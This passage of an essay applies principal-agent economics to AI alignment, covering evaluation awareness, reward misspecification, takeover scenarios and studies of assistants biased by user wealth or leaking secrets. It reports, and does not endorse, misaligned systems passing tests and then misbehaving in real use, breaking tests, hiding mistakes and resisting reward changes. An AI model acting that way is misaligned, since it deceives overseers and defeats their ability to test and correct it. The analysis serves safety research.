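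The system may also notice clues about whether a task is real. With commitment and enough tests, screening still works if every clue that can appear in real use also appears in each test with at least some minimum probability. A misaligned system must behave badly reasonably often after at least one of these clues, or it would gain too little from being deployed. That clue will keep appearing in the tests, so the system will eventually fail one.

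Screening can break down if some clue appears only in real use. Suppose R is 1, the clue appears in 60% of real tasks, and nothing identifies a test. By Chen and colleagues' formula, a misaligned system passes a single test 63% of the time, three tests 82% of the time, and four or more every time. Extra tests make screening worse here because the system can behave well whenever it is unsure and still behave badly in 60% of real tasks. When R is 1, even a very large number of tests can't screen perfectly if the clue appears in at least half of real tasks. Making tests realistic can therefore help more than adding more tests.

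The principal must also be able to judge behaviour in the tests. Kovařík and colleagues point out that a misaligned system that can do harm unnoticed never needs to behave well. Finally, the tests themselves must have no real consequences, but sometimes they do. Two reports by the AI company Anthropic, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) and *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), describe tests in which models affected real systems and organisations.

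### How often models recognise a test

The hardest assumption to satisfy is that tests look like real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to judge whether transcripts came from tests or real use, drawing on a collection of 413 test transcripts and 333 real ones. It measured success by AUROC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1.

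The scores ranged from 0.76, for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, to 0.89, for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest model tested from each of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI scored higher than that company's older ones, and all three companies have since released stronger models. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that a simple classifier could also separate test prompts from real ones using a model's internal activity, with an AUROC above 0.7 in all six models studied.

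These scores fit into a version of the game in which the system sees an imperfect clue in each round. If the clue is right equally often in tests and in real use, its accuracy equals its AUROC. The table shows a misaligned system's chance of deployment when R is 1, the clues are independent and the principal demands a perfect record:

| Number of tests | No clue | Clue right 76% of the time | Clue right 89% of the time |
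|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.44 | 0.70 |
| 10 | 0.0004 | 0.07 | 0.31 |
| 100 | Almost 0 | Almost 0 | 0.0006 |

At the highest accuracy, the principal needs about a hundred tests to achieve roughly what ten did without clues. This may overstate the problem for the models Li and colleagues studied, because a model that can spot a test when asked may not do so unprompted. Li and colleagues treat their scores as an upper bound, provided that the models answered honestly. An average score also can't show whether real use contains clues that never appear in tests, and such clues would matter more than the average.

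Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, from November 2026, uses a different measure. cheema (2026) explains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that an investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states reviews each transcript of an automated audit, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

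All of these transcripts came from tests, so the figures don't show how often the model suspects a test during real work. A model that always suspected a test would score very highly but couldn't tell tests from real work. cheema objects instead that the card gives little or no estimate of how much awareness of being tested changes behaviour, or in which direction.

Evidence on that question is mixed. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice added a line to one test telling the model that the test was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The game would lead us to expect Fable 5.2's response from a misaligned system, but an aligned one might also take the line as a reminder of the rules. peralice calls the work very tentative, since it took a couple of days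 and covers a single environment.

An OpenAI study, *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), compared six models in safety tests and in similar real situations, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured did. Correct and incorrect descriptions shifted its performance in opposite directions. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites further research which found that reasoning models behaved much the same when they said they were in a test, and that recognising a test and acting on that recognition were separate abilities.

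Current models therefore don't consistently behave like the misaligned system in the game, but a good test result has become harder to interpret. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute disagree about whether newer models behaved better in one of the institute's tests because of better training or because they were aware of the test. *A Calibrated Instrument* describes another case, in which an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

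## How far the principal-agent comparison holds for AI systems

Economists usually take an agent's preferences as given, but the developers of an AI system try to set them, often by choosing a reward function, a rule that scores the system's behaviour during training. The principal-agent comparison can still be defended because reward functions, like contracts, always leave things out. If a reward function captured everything people wanted, and the system learned to want exactly what the function rewarded, delegation would be safe and agency theory would be of little use.

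### Rewards as incomplete contracts

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, start from the ideal of a complete contract, which would fix the agent's reward for every action in every circumstance. Nobody writes such contracts, because people can't foresee everything, drafting is expensive and courts can't verify some facts. Designers of reward functions face similar obstacles, and no known training method can achieve some of the things they want. OpenAI once rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing game. The system learned to score highly by circling the same targets, and never finished the race.

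Suppose a robot earns a reward for each box it carries across a room, and one day a vase stands in its path. The robot knocks the vase over, because its reward function doesn't mention vases. A human worker paid by the box would walk around it, even though the contract doesn't mention vases either. Law and custom cover what the contract leaves out, since the worker might have to pay for the damage, lose the job or feel ashamed. A general instruction to leave everything undisturbed would not solve the problem, because the vase hardly matters if the boxes contain urgently needed medical equipment.

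This contrast is weaker for today's language models because they have learned from many texts about what people expect of a careful worker. But a model that has learned these expectations can still fail to meet them, and it does not pay damages when it does.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also note a limit to the comparison. A human agent has their own interests, while an AI system and its designer in principle share a goal that the designer chose, so a conflict arises only when the stated reward differs from what people want. They call a system weakly strategic if it pursues its stated reward at people's expense, and strongly strategic if it would also manipulate people or resist changes to its reward. The economics of multitasking already applies to weakly strategic systems. For example, if a self-driving car's designers can reliably reward speed but not courtesy, they may need to weaken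 the reward for speed.

Later work has extended the comparison. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) combines the economic theory with the common law of agency. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) applies the comparison to AI systems that assign tasks to other AI systems.

### When an incomplete goal does harm

An incomplete goal may still be useful. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) ask when pursuing such a goal leaves people worse off than they were at the start. In their model, people always prefer more of each of L attributes of the world. Resources are limited, so at some point more of one attribute means less of another. The AI system's goal includes only some of the attributes, and the system pursues it as far as it can.

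One of their examples is a website that recommends content. Its designers care about four attributes, and the total value is their sum. The squares of the four amounts can add up to at most 100. The designers reward only advertising revenue, which is easy to measure, and the quality of engagement, which takes more effort. They leave out diversity, which is also costly to measure, and community well-being, which is extremely hard to measure. Suppose the site starts out strong on the two attributes that the goal omits:

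| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Rewarded value | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 3 | 6.4 | 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Revenue and engagement are the right things to reward at first, because spending resources on either adds more value than spending them on diversity or well-being. By the midpoint this is no longer true, but the system keeps optimizing for revenue and engagement.

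The loss is limited here because no attribute can fall below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that, for any incomplete goal, the loss can become as large as we like under two conditions. First, moving far enough in any direction must lead to a world that is impossible or undesirable (formally, for every u, the feasible states worth at least u must form a closed and bounded set). Second, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall low enough. The first condition holds, for example, if value and resource use add up across attributes, every unit of an attribute uses at least some minimum amount of resources, and the value gained per unit of resources shrinks towards zero as an attribute grows. If people were happy to trade one attribute for another at a fixed rate, however much of each they had, some incomplete goals would do no harm.

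The theorem also assumes that nobody intervenes. If the system left every omitted attribute unchanged, any gain in the rewarded value would be a real gain. That is hard to arrange because the designers would need to protect many attributes they never specified.

People could instead revise the system's goal at regular intervals. This alone doesn't guarantee any improvement, because the system might destroy a great deal of well-being for a tiny increase in revenue before the first revision. But if the system never wastes resources, people can guarantee some improvement by always rewarding the attributes that currently add the most value for the resources they use. The revisions must be frequent enough to keep up with the system. In the website example, a reviewer who stopped the system at the midpoint would keep the total value of 20.

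This setting is harsher than one in which a manager proposes a project. A chief executive who rejects a proposal still has the status quo, but this AI system acts without asking, so the status quo may be gone by the time of the review.

### The dispute over catastrophe

*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) describes how failures of this kind might spread through a whole society. Machine learning makes it easier to pursue goals that people can measure quickly, such as reducing reported crimes, than goals that they can't, such as preventing crime. At first people notice the difference and improve the measures. Eventually the world becomes too complicated for them to do so, and they gradually lose control over its direction, perhaps while still getting richer.

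The second part of the scenario is more abrupt. Training may produce systems that seek influence, since performing well in training is a good way to gain influence. These systems behave well as long as people can recover from a failure. During a war or another crisis, when recovery is no longer possible, many of them stop cooperating at about the same time.

In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, Hanson (2019) replied that this doesn't fit what economists know about agents. Agents can earn "agency rents", gains beyond their ordinary pay, when others can't see everything they know and do. Hanson expects rents and losses to grow roughly in proportion to the activity, so people who get twice as much from their agents also lose about twice as much. Economists have found that hidden actions and noisy results make agents harder to manage, but they haven't found that intelligence does. Their models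 usually assume perfectly rational agents, yet the losses in these models are modest. Hanson gives the example of a twelve-year-old monarch, who would not obviously be worse off with more capable advisers.

Hanson is right about the usual assumption, but most of these models also assume a perfectly rational principal who knows what the agent could do and can turn it down. When the principal can't restrict the manager, a manager with opposed goals does more damage if he has more projects to choose from and better information. Agency theory therefore supports Hanson's conclusion where the principal can enforce restrictions, and the dispute is partly about whether people will be able to enforce them on AI systems.

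In May 2019, Stuart Armstrong answered the example of the monarch with two historical cases. Richard III, the protector of the young Edward V of England, took the throne from him, and the Empress Dowager Cixi put the Guangxu Emperor of China under house arrest. Armstrong argued that business agents behave better because institutions punish the worst abuses, and that those institutions might not be able to restrain powerful AI. The cases show that an agent can take everything from its principal, but not that clever advisers are more likely to do so. Because many adult rulers were also deposed, we would have to compare how often this happened to child and adult rulers.

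Christiano's own answer was that competition makes the young monarch give up influence to advisers. When a neighbouring kingdom gets cleverer advisers, the monarch has to rely more heavily on advisers to keep up. This argument doesn't require advisers to extract more from each task.

Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson reviewed the dispute in February 2020, after consulting several economists and both sides. They concluded that agency theory doesn't contradict Christiano's scenario but is of little use in assessing it. AI systems might earn ordinary rents and use them to gain influence. The disaster would come from how they later used that influence, which the models don't cover because it falls outside the delegated task.

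They thought the theory was even less informative about accidents, in which a system does something catastrophic that nobody foresaw. Most models rule this out by assuming that the principal knows every action open to the agent. An economist could drop the assumption, but the result would then follow almost directly from the actions the economist added. They found only two papers in which the principal was less rational than the agent.

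Hanson objected that critics can attack any theory by pointing to its assumptions, and that ordinary principals routinely fail to foresee things. This is a reasonable reply for AI systems that do ordinary jobs and are easy to replace. It is weaker for systems that courts and employers could not restrain, because past experience with agents comes mostly from settings where courts and employers were able to restrain them.

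Carlier and Davidson also set aside the research on permitted sets. They compared it to confining an AI system and noted that it assumes the confinement works. That objection is fair if the system can act without permission. But if a person must approve each proposal, the research helps that person decide which ones to approve.

Ben Garfinkel objects to the first part of Christiano's scenario on the grounds that societies have relied on more and more proxies since the industrial revolution, and have pursued them harder, yet life has mostly improved. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, though, pursuing a proxy can also help at first, and people who keep revising it can avoid the later decline. The historical record therefore fits both views, and it remains unclear whether people will be able to keep revising their proxies as AI systems become faster.

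Christiano's later accounts put more weight on people losing their alternatives. On the AI safety research podcast AXRP (2021), he imagined people delegating work to 100 billion AI "employees". By then people would have nobody else to turn to, and the employees could stop any attempt to reverse the change. *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover* (Christiano, 2023) describes AI systems that run factories, write most code and do most of the monitoring of other AI systems. Christiano thinks that even a good future will probably include a time when these systems could take over if they all wanted to. He also thinks that if the underlying problems are real, experiments will probably give clear evidence of them in advance.

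### Assistants that spend according to wealth

Phelps and Ranson answered Hanson in 2023 with an experiment in which agents based on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 overrode their principals' objectives in a simple shopping task. In September 2026, Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues followed with a much larger study, *Et Tu, Brute?*, of about 325,000 trials in which 13 models recommended flights, health insurance or doctoral programmes.

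The experiment used 32 invented users, all called Alex, to cover every combination of five traits, including whether the user was rich or poor. Each model could look up the user's profile or read the user's emails, and then recommended five options from the same list of 200. The requests were identical for rich and poor users. The table shows how much more the options recommended to rich users cost, on average, than those recommended to poor users when the model could look up the whole profile. The last column shows the results of repeating the flight test with the user's finances hidden.

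| Model | Flights | Insurance (per month) | Flights, finances hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $198 | $284 | $4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | $177 | $217 | $17 |
| GPT-5 | $107 | $191 | −$11 |
| GPT-5.5 | $92 | $122 | −$1 |
| GPT-5-nano | $13 | $56 | −$2 |

Hiding other traits did not narrow the gap and sometimes widened it. When Priyanshu and colleagues hid the user's employment, GPT-5.5's gap for insurance rose from $122 to $171. Emails could also reveal wealth. After reading two emails, Claude Opus 4.8 recommended rich users flights that cost $248 more, though the gap fell to $59 when it could read all ten.

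Much of this could be good service, because richer people may prefer a more comfortable flight. That explanation can be ruled out only when the user asked for the cheapest option. On those requests, Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended flights averaging $336 to rich users and $128 to poor ones. For GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.8, the gap was only about $20, so most of their overall gap came from requests that left room for judgement.

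When users instead set a price limit, such as $200 for a flight, the gap nearly vanished for most of the capable models, but not for Gemini 2.5 Flash. A price limit defines the permitted set by something the user can check, and it can work whatever the reason for the model's behaviour.

The results look like a learned bias. The gap is too consistent across separately trained families of models to be random error, and it depends on the model seeing signs of wealth. But there is no sign of a goal, because the models earned nothing from a more expensive flight. The Beijing experiments could remove the doctors' profit to show that they were responding to it, but here there was no profit to remove. Priyanshu and colleagues suggest that a model may interpret "cheapest" according to what it thinks the user can afford, and they do not assume that the models have intentions. Their name for the effect,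 "adversarial delegation", suggests more hostility than the evidence supports.

### Assistants that give away secrets

In *Loyal Agents* (September 2026), Huang, Chen and colleagues studied assistants that deal with other parties on a user's behalf. In one kind of test, an assistant might negotiate a rent without revealing how much the user could afford. A second model tried to work out the user's private facts from the conversation alone. In another, the assistant had to choose the right option for the user even though someone had added misleading material, such as a fake endorsement.

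They wrote 10,298 test cases and used most of them to train small models. For the negotiations, a model's reward was its usefulness to the user minus half of what it leaked, with more sensitive facts counting for more.

| Model | Private information leaked | Correct decisions despite manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 11% | 88% |
| GPT-5.5 | 19% | 84% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, before training | 37% | 59% |
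| Llama-3.1-8B, after training | 6% | 71% |
| Marin-8B, before training | 57% | 52% |
| Marin-8B, after training | 13% | 80% |

The trained models also became more useful to the user, so they did not protect secrets simply by refusing to talk. Prompting for loyalty was less reliable. It cut Llama's leakage to 19% but slightly raised Claude Opus 4.8's.

These failures look mostly like errors, perhaps encouraged by a learned habit of volunteering information. The trained models typically leaked something by adding a supporting fact that nobody had asked for. Their wrong decisions often came from poor reasoning about genuine evidence. The tests did not reward models for helping the other side.

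Doing well on the tests doesn't rule out hidden goals, since a system with a hidden goal might also learn to do well on them. Neither study varied what the model stood to gain, which would test for a hidden goal more directly. Newer models have since overtaken the strongest ones in both studies, so the exact figures may be out of date.

### The assumptions behind an acceptance threshold

A threshold can guarantee half of the first-best without knowledge of the agent's goals, but only if several other conditions hold. AI systems meet some of these conditions better than human agents do.

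People can often verify simple proposals. A traveller can see the price of a flight, and a computer can check a formal proof. Checking is hardest for the goals that worry Christiano, such as giving advice that helps someone find the truth rather than merely persuading them. An AI system may also be able to tamper with the check. Christiano (2023) describes possibilities ranging from flattering the person who judges the work, to writing code that breaks the tests, to taking over a server to hide mistakes.

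Even rare failures of verification can outweigh the gains from delegation. In the ten-project example, a threshold of 0.77 gives the firm 0.78 on average, even with an opposed manager. Suppose that one time in a hundred, the system wins approval for a proposal that looks good but does harm worth 100. The firm then loses about 0.23 on average and would do better to accept nothing.

Rejecting an AI system's choice can do more harm when people have already handed more over to it. Someone who dislikes a recommended flight can ignore it and search again, but a company whose AI system is halfway through rebuilding its accounts may not be able to restore the old ones. People might not be able to refuse Christiano's 100 billion employees at all. A threshold is therefore most useful before the system acts and while people still have another way to do the work.

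The odds of a good proposal are in one respect easier to learn with an AI system than with a human agent, because a firm can run the same system on thousands of past cases and record how good its proposals are. These results may not carry over if the system behaves differently when it detects a test, or if the developer replaces it with a new version. The guarantee also requires the options' values to be independent, but if the same model drafts ten plans, one mistaken assumption can spoil them all.

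The system must also gain from having a proposal accepted, or it may withhold good ones. Present-day assistants seem to meet this condition: in Priyanshu and colleagues' study, they gave the full five recommendations in 98.2% of trials. Developers can also reward systems for useful proposals. The influence-seeking systems in *What failure looks like* would meet the condition too, at least early on, because they gain influence by being useful. They would fail other conditions by deceiving the people who check their proposals or by acting without approval.

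A firm can easily commit to a rule by having software block whatever the rule forbids, but competition may tempt people to remove the block. With ten projects and a system indifferent to the firm's interests, accepting only projects worth at least 0.73 to the firm raises its expected payoff from 0.5 to 0.83. A firm that keeps this rule should do better than a rival that accepts everything, as long as checking costs less than 0.33.

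If the system shares the firm's goals, however, the firm gets 0.88 with the threshold and 0.91 without it, and dropping the threshold also saves the cost of checking. Competition therefore puts the most pressure on firms to stop checking the systems that seem best aligned, including any that are only behaving well for now. Firms are even more likely to drop rules that protect outsiders, because they bear the whole cost of those rules. Christiano makes a similar point about countries, which may fall behind economically and militarily if they slow down.

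### Copying, inspection and retraining

A principal also has powers over an AI system that no employer has over a human agent, such as copying it and running it many times under slightly different conditions. The Beijing researchers had to send people to hospitals in person, whereas Priyanshu and colleagues could change one trait of an imaginary user at a time across hundreds of thousands of trials. Competition between managers protects a firm when the managers have different options to offer, but competition between copies of one system protects the principal less, because the copies tend to miss the same things and may all fail together.

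A developer can also inspect the system. Rauba and colleagues argue that a principal may fail to see what the system has read, how its internal parameters work and the reasoning behind its answer. Keeping records can often show what the system has read. Priyanshu and colleagues logged every search and every email their models opened, and found that GPT-5-nano looked up the user's finances in 87% of trials but made little use of them. The parameters are harder to interpret, because a developer can read every number without understanding what they do together. An explanation written afterwards may also leave out the reasoning that mattered.

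Retraining changes the delegation problem most, because it lets the principal alter the agent's payoffs, which most delegation models treat as fixed. A firm that wants to change a human agent's contract usually has to offer something in return. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield note that developers can in theory override an AI system's reward at any time, but that a strongly strategic system might resist, and developers would in effect have to compensate it for the change.

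Retraining can also teach the wrong lesson. Suppose a system disables a server to hide a mistake, and its developers find out and penalise it. The system may learn not to hide mistakes, or to hide them where the developers won't look. Either would avoid the penalty, and Christiano considers it very unclear which one training would produce.
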